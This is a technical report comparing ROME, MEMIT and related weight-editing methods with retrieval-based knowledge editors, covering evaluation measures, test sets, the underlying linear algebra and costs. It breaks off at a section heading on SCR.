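# ROME and MEMIT compared with retrieval-based knowledge editing: time, tokens, memory and accuracy

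## What a knowledge edit is and how its cost and success are measured

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing particular facts in a large language model's answers while leaving the rest of its behavior as it was. Researchers do this in two main ways. Weight editing changes some of the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, so that the model produces the new fact unaided. The main examples here are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer). Retrieval-based editing leaves the parameters unchanged, keeps the new facts in an external store and fetches the relevant ones for each question.

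Language models need editing because developers train them on a fixed collection of text, so their parameters don't reflect later events. A model whose training text stops in 2023 will name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, although Keir Starmer replaced him in July 2024. Retraining the model would correct the answer, but it would take far too much computation for such a small change. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, collected factual changes from five months of Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts. Written out as questions and answers, the changes came to about 6.9 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), less than one two-millionth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new material, takes far less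 computation than starting over, but it can make the model lose knowledge it had before.

### The parts of a transformer that matter for editing

The models in this comparison are transformers. A transformer takes in a text, the prompt, and splits it into tokens. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that stands for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

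h(new) = h(old) + a + m

Here a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The MLP consists mainly of two weight matrices, W_in and W_out. For an input x, m = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. ROME and MEMIT rewrite W_out. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

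A model uses the same weight matrices for every question but computes its hidden states afresh each time. A change to a matrix therefore affects every later question without adding computation, whereas a sentence placed in the prompt affects only that question, and the model has to process its tokens every time it appears.

"Embedding" can also mean a single vector that represents a whole sentence. A separate, usually smaller model produces these vectors and gives similar ones to sentences with similar meanings. A retriever, the component that searches a store of edits, usually compares embeddings of this kind.

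### Edits one at a time, in batches and in sequence

Most studies write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). An edit replaces the object, so (s, r, o) becomes (s, r, o*). *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that this report uses throughout. A model answers that the software engineer Watts Humphrey attended Trinity College, and the edit changes the answer to the University of Michigan. The edited triple is (Watts Humphrey, university attended, University of Michigan). The test does not depend on where Humphrey really studied, and many test edits are deliberately false.

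A triple has a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT. They also rule out conflicting requests, which would give the same subject and relation two different objects. Some knowledge fits the triple format badly, such as an event with several participants, which takes several prompts and answers to describe.

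"A thousand edits" can mean three things. In single editing, the experimenter makes one edit, tests the model and restores the original before the next edit, so a thousand edits produce a thousand models with one change each. Yao and colleagues describe this as the default procedure. Batch editing inserts many facts in one joint update. Sequential editing inserts facts one after another, singly or in batches, without restoring the model in between. Sequential editing is closest to practice, since corrections arrive over months. The two families' operations also differ most in this setting, because a weight editor changes the same matrices repeatedly while a retrieval-based editor only adds entries to its store.

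### Four measures of success

An editing method has to change the intended answers and leave the others unchanged. The table gives one test question for each of the four usual measures.

| Measure | Test question | Answer that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | University of Michigan |
| Generalization | Where did Watts Humphrey go to university? | University of Michigan |
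| Locality | What university did Samuel Beckett attend? | Trinity College, as before the edit |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in as a student? | Ann Arbor |

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define the measures for a model f₀ that becomes fₜ after t edits in a row. Reliability is the share of edit prompts x for which fₜ(x) is the new answer, taken over all t edits, so an editor that overwrites its earlier edits scores lower. Generalization is the same share over rephrased prompts, and portability is the same share over questions whose answers follow from the edits. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts for which fₜ(x) = f₀(x). The ROME and MEMIT papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

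The Ann Arbor question tests portability fairly only if the model already knows where the University of Michigan is. Yao and colleagues, who introduced the measure, kept only questions whose second fact the model could supply. Their portability tests also cover aliases of the subject and reversed relations. *EAMET* (2025) likewise combines aliases, reasoning questions and logical consequences into one portability figure. A single score can therefore hide a large difference between how well a model recognizes another name for Humphrey and how well it works out where he lived.

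Locality scores are harder to interpret because many studies don't measure locality as it is defined. They compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset instead of with the model's answer before the edit. If the model never knew the reference answer, it fails the question whether or not the edit did any damage. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, reports a score of 24.2% on one such test for a model with no edits, so a low score on that test has to be compared with that baseline.

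A second method checks only whether the old object remains more probable than the new one. In the Beckett question, the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to Trinity College than to the University of Michigan, even if its answer is now a third university. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize both methods in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* and propose measuring how far the model's whole distribution of next-token probabilities has moved. For now, locality figures from different studies are seldom comparable.

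### The test sets

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a question-answering dataset. It suits editing because people wrote several phrasings of each question, such as the one that *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) quotes, "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?" Its locality questions come from a different dataset, Natural Questions, and have no connection with the edited subjects. The ROME paper considers them an insensitive test for that reason, since damage is most likely to show on neighboring subjects. Versions of zsRE also differ: Meng and colleagues use it to insert correct facts, while *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) describes a version with counterfactual answers.

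CounterFact, which the ROME paper introduced, contains 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The dataset uses false statements because a model that already gave the new answer would pass even if the edit had failed. Each record includes paraphrases, as well as prompts about neighboring subjects for which the original object is true. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) illustrates the design with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, after which the Louvre should still be in Paris. That study makes the locality test harder by putting the edited statement before the question about the Louvre.

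WikiData-counterfact also consists of invented changes to facts from Wikidata, and it includes questions that require inference from the edit. It is one of six datasets in KnowEdit, a benchmark that *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced. The dataset keeps to well-known subjects because models often hold no facts about obscure ones to modify, as *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains.

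Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit from real changes to Wikidata. It holds 506,035 question-answer pairs, dated February to July 2024 and divided into eight time steps, along with rephrased questions, locality questions and questions that combine two facts. One of these combines the fact that "podcast" is named after the iPod with the fact that Apple manufactures the iPod. Both facts are edits, so the model must have absorbed both to answer correctly, whereas the Ann Arbor question relies on one edit and one older fact.

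### Teacher forcing and autoregressive evaluation

Scores also depend on how the tester gets an answer from the model. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the correct answer given the question and the correct tokens before it, whatever it predicted earlier. The score is often the share of tokens that match. Suppose the correct answer is "University of Michigan", which is three tokens long. An edited model that still predicts "Trinity" first gets the first token wrong, but once the tester supplies "University", it can predict "of" from ordinary English. It may score a third or even two thirds for an answer that a user would have read as "Trinity College".

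Autoregressive evaluation makes the model generate the answer itself. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error affects the rest of the answer, as it would in use. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this difference as one reason editors that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse when the model has to generate. When Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 model on zsRE questions where its own answer disagreed with the reference, teacher forcing still counted 37.6% of the tokens as correct.

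Teacher forcing also leaks the length of the answer. The test stops when the correct answer is complete, so it misses whatever the model would have written next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects with single edits to Llama-3-8B, on 3,000 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. When the prompt held only the question, switching from teacher forcing to generation lowered ROME's reliability only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model decide where to stop, with another language model as judge, lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. With task instructions in the prompt, the two drops were 7.9 and 22.7 points. Most of the inflation in this experiment therefore came from the cut-off. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name but then kept repeating it, which would make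 the output unusable for a program that expects only the answer, though a person could still find the fact in it.

Testing an edit on generated text can also give misleading results. Many studies search the text for the expected string, which can appear in an unrelated statement. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to complete a sentence about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It passed because "Rome" appeared later, in a sentence about his birth. CounterFact's original scoring doesn't use generated text. It counts an edit as successful when the new object is more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

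The scoring method can determine whether weight editing or retrieval looks better. On CounterFact, Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT scored higher than two editors that place the facts in the prompt when they compared probabilities, but lower than both when they used teacher forcing or generation. Autoregressive results are the safer guide for comparing weight editing with retrieval, and He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, and Ren and colleagues both use them.

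### Four kinds of cost

"Efficient" is ambiguous in this field because an editor can use little of one resource and a lot of another. Four kinds of resource use need to be reported separately.

One-time setup is the work done before the first edit. ROME and MEMIT need a key covariance matrix, which summarizes the vectors that a layer normally receives. Yao and colleagues note that computing this matrix can take hours to days, but it can be reused for later edits to the same model. A retrieval-based editor needs a retriever, which may be ready-made or need training. Studies often leave setup out of their timings, which understates the time per edit much more over ten edits than over ten thousand.

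The main measure of the resources an edit uses is edit time, the wall-clock time needed to make one change. For a batch, the time per edit is the total time divided by the number of edits. Another measure is the graphics-card memory the computation occupies while it runs, which can determine whether an operator can make the edit at all.

Inference time is the wall-clock time needed to answer one question after editing. Ren and colleagues report it as a multiple of the unedited model's time, and they fix every answer at 50 tokens so that a model that writes longer answers does not appear slower. Retrieval-based editors add to inference time by searching for facts and by lengthening the prompt with the facts they fetch. The added tokens are also worth counting separately because many commercial services charge by the token.

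Storage is the space that edits take up between questions. A rewritten weight matrix is the same size as the original, so the edited model takes up no more space after a thousand edits than after one. An edit memory grows with every fact added, at a rate that depends on whether it stores text, embeddings or hidden states.

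## How ROME and MEMIT write facts into the weights

ROME and MEMIT change a model's answer by adding a correction to W_out, the second weight matrix of an MLP. Each method finds the input to W_out that represents the fact's subject, and an output that would make the model give the new answer. It then solves an equation for the correction that makes W_out map that input to that output. The choice of layer comes from an experiment called causal tracing.

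### Where a model recalls a fact

Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer. Meng and colleagues developed it in the ROME paper and applied it to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They ran the model three times on each prompt. In the first run, they saved every hidden state as the model processed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it normally completes with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hid the identity of the building and made "Seattle" much less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became more probable again, the answer depended on information in that state.

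Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. The experimenters also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time because restoring one layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

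Meng and colleagues concluded that recall happens in two stages. When the model processes the last token of a subject, MLPs in the middle layers add information about that subject to the hidden state. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Not every fact fits this pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" made little difference.

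These averages are a poor guide to any single fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each fact at several layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding each fact's own tracing result raised that figure only to 94.8%. At layer 6, their default, ROME did slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace there. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last.

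Middle layers are still a sensible default for edits. In the ROME paper, edits to GPT-2 XL carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at around layer 18, and edits to late layers did worse. But tracing a particular fact barely helps in deciding where to edit it, and a successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there.

### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

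In the MLP formula m = W_out σ(W_in x), ROME and MEMIT treat the input to W_out, k = σ(W_in x), as a key and the output, m = W_out k, as the value stored under it. For example, when a model processes "Watts Humphrey", the input to W_out at the token "Humphrey" is the key for Humphrey, and the output is the information this layer adds about him.

The key represents only the subject. In the prompt "Watts Humphrey attended", the model processes "Humphrey" before "attended", so the key cannot depend on the relation. The model therefore uses the same value for every question about Humphrey, and later attention layers select the part relevant to the prompt. An edit that changes his university has to leave the rest of the value usable.

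A matrix can store many such pairs at once, an idea that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972. If all the keys had length one and were perpendicular, the matrix W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … would return every value exactly. (The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product vkᵀ is a matrix.) In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys could be perpendicular, but the layer receives far more inputs than that, so real keys overlap. ROME and MEMIT rely on the assumption that training has made W the matrix that minimizes the total squared error between Wk and v over all the stored pairs.

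Because keys overlap, a change made for one key also alters the output for others. The key covariance matrix C helps limit this. It is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that a layer normally receives, and it shows which directions those keys use heavily and which they hardly use. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so to estimate C, the editor runs Wikipedia text through the model and records the vectors that reach W_out. The ROME paper describes a sample of 100,000 vectors, whereas *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the original MEMIT procedure at about 44 million per edited layer. The formulas below use the inverse of C, which exists only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J.

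### ROME, step by step

**Finding the key.** The vector that enters W_out at "Humphrey" depends partly on the text before the name. ROME therefore has the model generate 20 short random passages, ten of them five tokens long and ten of them ten tokens long. It places each in front of "Watts Humphrey", records the key every time and takes the average:

k = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here xⱼ is one of the N random passages and s is the subject. When Meng and colleagues left out the passages, ROME's combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

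**Finding the value.** ROME now looks for an output that would make the model answer "University of Michigan". It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at the token "Humphrey" with a trial vector z, and improves z by gradient descent. At each step it calculates how a small change in each entry of z would affect a loss, and moves z in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss has two parts:

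loss(z) = −(average of log P(o* | xⱼ + prompt)) + penalty

The first part shrinks as the new object o* becomes more probable after the prompt, again averaged over the random passages. The penalty grows as z changes how the model continues "Watts Humphrey is a", which should still lead to something like "software engineer". After at most 20 steps, ROME uses the resulting vector as the value v.

The penalty does not always preserve the subject's identity. One CounterFact edit makes Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2. After ROME made that edit, GPT-2 XL sometimes wrote about the game as if it were office software.

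**Inserting the pair.** The last step is to find a new matrix W′ that returns v for k exactly and disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V, the problem is:

minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

The original W was already the best fit without the constraint, and so it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint introduces an unknown column vector L (a Lagrange multiplier), and the condition for the best fit becomes W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which nobody knows, and leaves (W′ − W)KKᵀ = Lkᵀ. The matrix KKᵀ is C multiplied by the number of keys. That number cancels out of the final result, so C can take its place:

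W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Requiring W′k = v then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator v − Wk is the difference between the output the edit requires and the matrix's current output. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much of the correction each input receives. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ shrinks its components in directions where the old keys are large, which shifts the correction toward directions where they are smaller. A column multiplied by a row gives a rank-one matrix, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

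### A two-by-two example

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because C records squares, the old keys are typically twice as large in the first direction as in the second. The edit must make the key k = (1, 1) return v = (1, 3) instead of (1, 1).

1. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ divides its first entry by 4 and gives (0.25, 1).
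2. The denominator of L is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
3. The gap v − Wk is (0, 2), so L = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. The correction L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has a first row of zeros and a second row of 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6).

Adding the correction to W gives W′ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]], where each inner pair is a row. For the edited key, the second output is 0.4 + 2.6 = 3, as the edit requires.

The edit also changes the outputs for other keys, but ROME makes the change larger for keys in the less common direction. The key (1, 0), which lies in the common direction, used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4. The output for (0, 1), in the less common direction, shifts by 1.6. Without C, the calculation would treat both directions alike and give the matrix [[1, 0], [1, 2]], which satisfies the same constraint but shifts the output for each of these keys by 1. Averaged over old keys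 with this C, the squared shift is 3.2 with ROME's correction and 5 without C.

### Inserting many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its formula gives earlier edits no special protection, because C summarizes only the keys sampled beforehand. If a second edit to the matrix above requires the key (0, 1) to return (0, 1) again, ROME produces [[1, 0], [0.4, 1]]. This satisfies the second edit, but the key (1, 1) now returns (1, 1.4), so most of the first edit is lost. Solving for the two edits together would give [[1, 0], [2, 1]], which satisfies both but shifts the output for the common key (1, 0) by 2. Real keys have thousands of entries and usually overlap much less, so one later edit does far less harm, but the losses add up over many edits.

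MEMIT solves for a whole batch of facts together, and Meng and colleagues used it to insert as many as 10,000. It first computes one target vector per fact. For the Humphrey edit in GPT-J, MEMIT takes the hidden state at "Humphrey" after layer 8, the last layer it will change, and uses 25 steps of gradient descent to find an addition to that state that makes "University of Michigan" probable. It limits the addition's length to three quarters of the original hidden state's length. ROME's target is an output of one MLP, whereas MEMIT's is a complete hidden state, which several MLPs can build up together. MEMIT finds every target on the unedited model, so the targets can be computed independently.

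For each layer that it changes, MEMIT places the subjects' keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the outputs it wants from that layer as the columns of M. It then looks for the matrix that minimizes the sum of two errors:

minimize ‖W′K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖W′K − M‖²

K₀ and M₀ hold the old keys and values. The first term measures damage to what the layer already stored, and the second measures how far the new facts are from their targets. Writing W′ as W + D and solving as before gives:

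D = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M − WK

R holds the gap for each new fact, as v − Wk does in ROME. The unknown K₀ appears only through C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, which MEMIT estimates by multiplying the key covariance matrix C by a chosen number λ.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first edits layer 3's matrix, aiming to cover one sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and the target. It then runs the prompts through the model again, because the edit has altered the inputs to every later layer. It assigns one fifth of the remaining difference to layer 4, one quarter of what is then left to layer 5, and so on, with layer 8 assigned all that remains. If every edit achieved its full share, each would contribute one sixth of the original difference. When an edit achieves less, later edits make up part of the shortfall.

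Spreading the edits over several layers keeps the change to each matrix small, and it helps most with large batches. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested MEMIT on a single layer to separate the effect of spreading from that of the formula. A single layer handled batches of up to 1,024 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, but several layers gave better results for larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, a single layer handled batches of only 256, and spreading larger batches over several layers did not help.

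### An exact constraint or a compromise

The two formulas give different corrections in the two-by-two example. With one new key, k = (1, 1), and C₀ equal to C, the matrix C₀ + KKᵀ is [[5, 1], [1, 2]]. The second row of MEMIT's correction is then (0.22, 0.89), compared with (0.4, 1.6) for ROME.

| Key | Original output | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2.11) |
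| (1, 0), common direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0.22) |
| (0, 1), less common direction | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 1.89) |

MEMIT moves the second output for the edited key from 1 to 2.11, short of the target of 3. ROME must reach 3 exactly, however much that disturbs the outputs for old keys. MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on the new fact and the old ones, so it stops where moving closer to 3 would add more error than it removes. Both corrections point in the same direction, but MEMIT's correction and its side effects are five ninths the size of ROME's.

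The number λ decides where MEMIT stops. For a single fact, the share of the gap that MEMIT closes in one layer is:

q / (λ + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k

In the example, q is 1.25, so with λ = 1 the share is 1.25/2.25, or five ninths. Setting λ to 10 would protect the old keys more strongly and move the second output only to 1.22, while a λ of 0.1 would move that output to 2.85. As λ approaches zero, MEMIT's update for a single fact approaches ROME's.

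In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000. Both λ and q are much larger there than in the example. Averaged over the keys that went into C, q equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. For a key with that average q, a single edit would close about half of the gap assigned to one layer, much as in the example. Spreading the edit over several layers partly makes up for this shortfall. If six layers each closed five ninths of their share, and the model passed their contributions on unchanged, together they would close about 82% of the original gap.

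Changing λ produces the same trade-off. As Meng and colleagues raised it, specificity and fluency improved while efficacy and generalization declined. The combined score was highest when λ was around 10,000. The researchers also found that for small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity, which they attributed to ROME's hard constraint.

ROME and MEMIT perform similarly on single edits, although their formulas differ. Gupta and colleagues compared the two formulas on 1,000 CounterFact facts, making one edit at a time and limiting each method to one layer. In GPT-J, both had an efficacy of 100%, and their generalization and locality scores differed by at most 0.2 points. The gap was larger in Llama-2-7B, in the direction expected from the formulas. ROME generalized to 96.7% of paraphrases and MEMIT to 91.7%, while MEMIT had the better locality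 score, 82.8% against 80.8%.

The same study extended ROME's hard constraint to batches of edits, in a method called EMMET. Its formula requires the keys in a batch to be independent. Two edits about Watts Humphrey, one to his university and one to his birthplace, would violate this requirement because they share a key but need different values. Even with independent keys, the calculation was numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 times the identity matrix before inverting. This addition turns the hard constraint back into a compromise. The resulting formula is algebraically the same as MEMIT's, with 0.1 in place of λ, so it is unsurprising that the two methods performed similarly in batches of up to 10,000 edits.

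### AlphaEdit

MEMIT accepts some damage to old facts whenever this improves the fit to new ones by more. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to rule out that exchange. It looks for directions that the old keys do not use, known as the null space of K₀, and allows corrections to act only there. A correction D that satisfies DK₀ = 0 leaves every old output as it was, because (W + D)K₀ = WK₀. To find these directions, AlphaEdit splits K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how heavily the old keys use it. In practice hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the method keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is below 0.01. From these it builds a projection matrix P, which removes the part of a correction that lies in any other direction. The two formulas for a series of edits are closely related:

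MEMIT: D = R Kᵀ (K_p K_pᵀ + K Kᵀ + C₀)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: D = R Kᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which both formulas now protect. P does not depend on the new facts, so it can be calculated once for a layer and reused for all later edits to that layer.

The protection depends on the sample of old keys and the cutoff of 0.01. AlphaEdit also needs directions that the old keys barely use. In the two-by-two example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, both above the cutoff, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could not make the edit. Real layers have thousands of directions, and the sampled keys barely use some of them, but a long series of edits has to share those. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main scores after 2,000 edits but found sharp drops by 5,000, which they suggest may come from running out of these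 directions.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit does not work on every architecture. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, it made the new object more probable than the old one in only 45% of cases on Google's Gemma-2-2B, compared with 99% on Llama-3-8B. They have not proved why, but they think the likely cause is that Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the hidden state, whereas this family of methods assumes that a change in W_out adds directly to that state. AlphaEdit also failed on Microsoft's Phi-3, which combines some of the weight matrices that other models keep separate.

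### Why an edited model does no extra work per token

ROME and MEMIT add each correction to a weight matrix of the same shape, so the edited model takes up no more space than the original. In GPT-2 XL, W_out has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or 10.24 million numbers. ROME's correction depends on only 8,000 numbers, the 1,600 in L and the 6,400 in C⁻¹k, but ROME multiplies them out into a full matrix, adds it to W_out and replaces W_out with the sum. The editor can then discard the key, the value and the covariance matrix, or keep them for later edits. In GPT-J, MEMIT adds a correction to each of six matrices.

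An edit changes the numbers in a matrix but not its dimensions, so multiplying a token's key by that matrix takes the same number of multiplications and additions after one edit or ten thousand. The time per token therefore stays the same, although a response will take longer if an edit leads the model to write a longer answer.

GRACE, an editor that Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) compared with ROME and MEMIT in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, adds a step when the model answers. It stores its edits in a separate codebook and uses a threshold to check whether an input should draw on it. ROME and MEMIT avoid that check by changing the model's weights, which drift further from their original values with each edit. Lin and colleagues identify this drift as the main cause of the damage they observed after many edits.

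## How retrieval-based editors store and fetch facts

ROME and MEMIT do their work when an edit arrives, while a retrieval-based editor does much of its work when a question arrives. It has to determine whether a stored edit bears on the question and, if so, make the answer follow the edit. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the set of questions whose correct answers the edit changes. Retrieval-based editors differ mainly in how they test whether a question is within that scope.

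Once the Humphrey edit is in the store, the editor should apply it to both wordings of the question about his university. It should ignore the edit for the question about Samuel Beckett's university and for "Where was Watts Humphrey born?", which concerns a different fact about Humphrey.

The table lists what each editor stores, what it runs for every question and what needs training.

| Editor | Store | Work on every question | Training |
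|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-and-prompt | New facts as sentences, with their embeddings | A search, then the model on a longer prompt | None with a ready-made retriever |
| IKE | New facts and worked examples, as text | The model on a much longer prompt | None |
| SCR | New facts as sentences, with their embeddings | A search, a model call to pick a fact, a model call to answer | None with a ready-made retriever |
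| SERAC | Edits as text | A classifier, then either the original model or a small second one | The classifier and the second model, before the first edit |
| GRACE | Hidden states, replacement vectors and radii | A distance check inside one layer | One vector per new entry |
| HoReN | Hidden states scaled to length one, and vectors to add | A similarity check inside one layer | One vector per new entry |
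| WISE | An edited copy of one weight matrix | A comparison of the copy with the original matrix | The copy, as edits arrive |

### Facts kept as text

The simplest design, retrieve-and-prompt, turns the edited triple into a sentence such as "Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan." An embedding model computes a vector for the sentence, and the editor stores the two together. When a question arrives, the retriever computes its vector and compares it with every stored vector, usually by dot product or cosine similarity. The editor then places the k most similar sentences before the question. The language model processes them like any other text, and its attention layers can copy "University of Michigan" from the sentence into the answer. None of these steps changes the model's weights or requires gradient descent.

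Pohl and colleagues tested a version of this design that does not check whether a question falls within an edit's scope. Its retriever, a ready-made model called Contriever, always returns the four nearest edits, because the hardest questions in one of their datasets depend on four. The language model would therefore receive four facts with the Beckett question even if none of them concerned Beckett.

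To measure side effects, Pohl and colleagues ran the editor on tasks unrelated to the edits, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, in which it picks a plausible continuation. Performance fell as the store grew from one edit to 16, because the prompt then contained four irrelevant sentences instead of one. It mostly recovered with still larger stores. They attribute the recovery to a large store being more likely to hold sentences close enough to the passage to do little harm. MEMIT affected performance on these tasks less than retrieval did.

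An editor can also skip retrieval and put every edit into every prompt. In the same experiments, this approach lost accuracy on zsRE and CounterFact with batches of more than 64 edits, because the prompt exceeded the models' context window (the maximum length of text they can process) and the surplus edits were cut off. Newer models have longer windows, but a store that keeps growing will eventually exceed them too.

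In-context Knowledge Editing (IKE) puts the new fact in the prompt, along with demonstrations of how to answer questions given a new fact. Zheng, Li and colleagues developed it in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), partly because companies increasingly offer models as online services, which give customers no access to the weights. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes three kinds of demonstration: copy, update and retain. If the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a copy demonstration repeats it, an update demonstration pairs a reworded question about the tower's location with the answer "Rome", and a retain demonstration pairs a question about the Louvre's location with the answer "Paris".

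The three kinds correspond to reliability, generalization and locality, which *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as competing constraints on a single prompt. According to *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, retain demonstrations show the model that an edit has limits, but too many of them lengthen the prompt and can make the model revert to its old answer. That study therefore adapts the number of demonstrations to the edit, whereas IKE fixes it in advance. IKE used 32 in the original CounterFact experiments, with an embedding model choosing the records most similar to the edited one.

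IKE's retriever looks for demonstrations. The prompt can be written only once the new fact relevant to the question has been identified, so an operator with a thousand edits needs another step to find the right one. The method in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which is meant to replace IKE's long editing prompt with a much shorter one that has the same effect, also needs this step.

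### Why similarity cannot settle whether an edit applies

To keep irrelevant facts out of the prompt, the editor can use a stored fact only if its similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. This works for the Beckett question if the store holds nothing about Beckett or his university. It works badly for the question about Humphrey's birthplace, because an embedding summarizes what a text is about and the question has the same subject as the stored sentence. Whether the edit applies depends on the relation, which may account for only a small part of the embedding.

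He and colleagues found this pattern when they compared test questions with the contents of a store. Their locality questions, which ask about a different attribute of the edited subject, scored high on similarity to the stored facts. One edit in their data makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. His mother's name should stay the same, even though a question about her closely resembles the edit. The edit doesn't mention money, but the currency of his country of citizenship should change to the Syrian pound. Another test prompt asks for his country of citizenship "which is not Syria". The expected answer is the old fact, America, although the prompt contains nearly every word of the edit.

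Lowering the retrieval threshold admits more questions that depend indirectly on the edit, but also more that only share its subject. Raising it excludes more of both. The editor therefore needs a way to compare the content of the question with the stored fact.

### SCR: the model picks the fact

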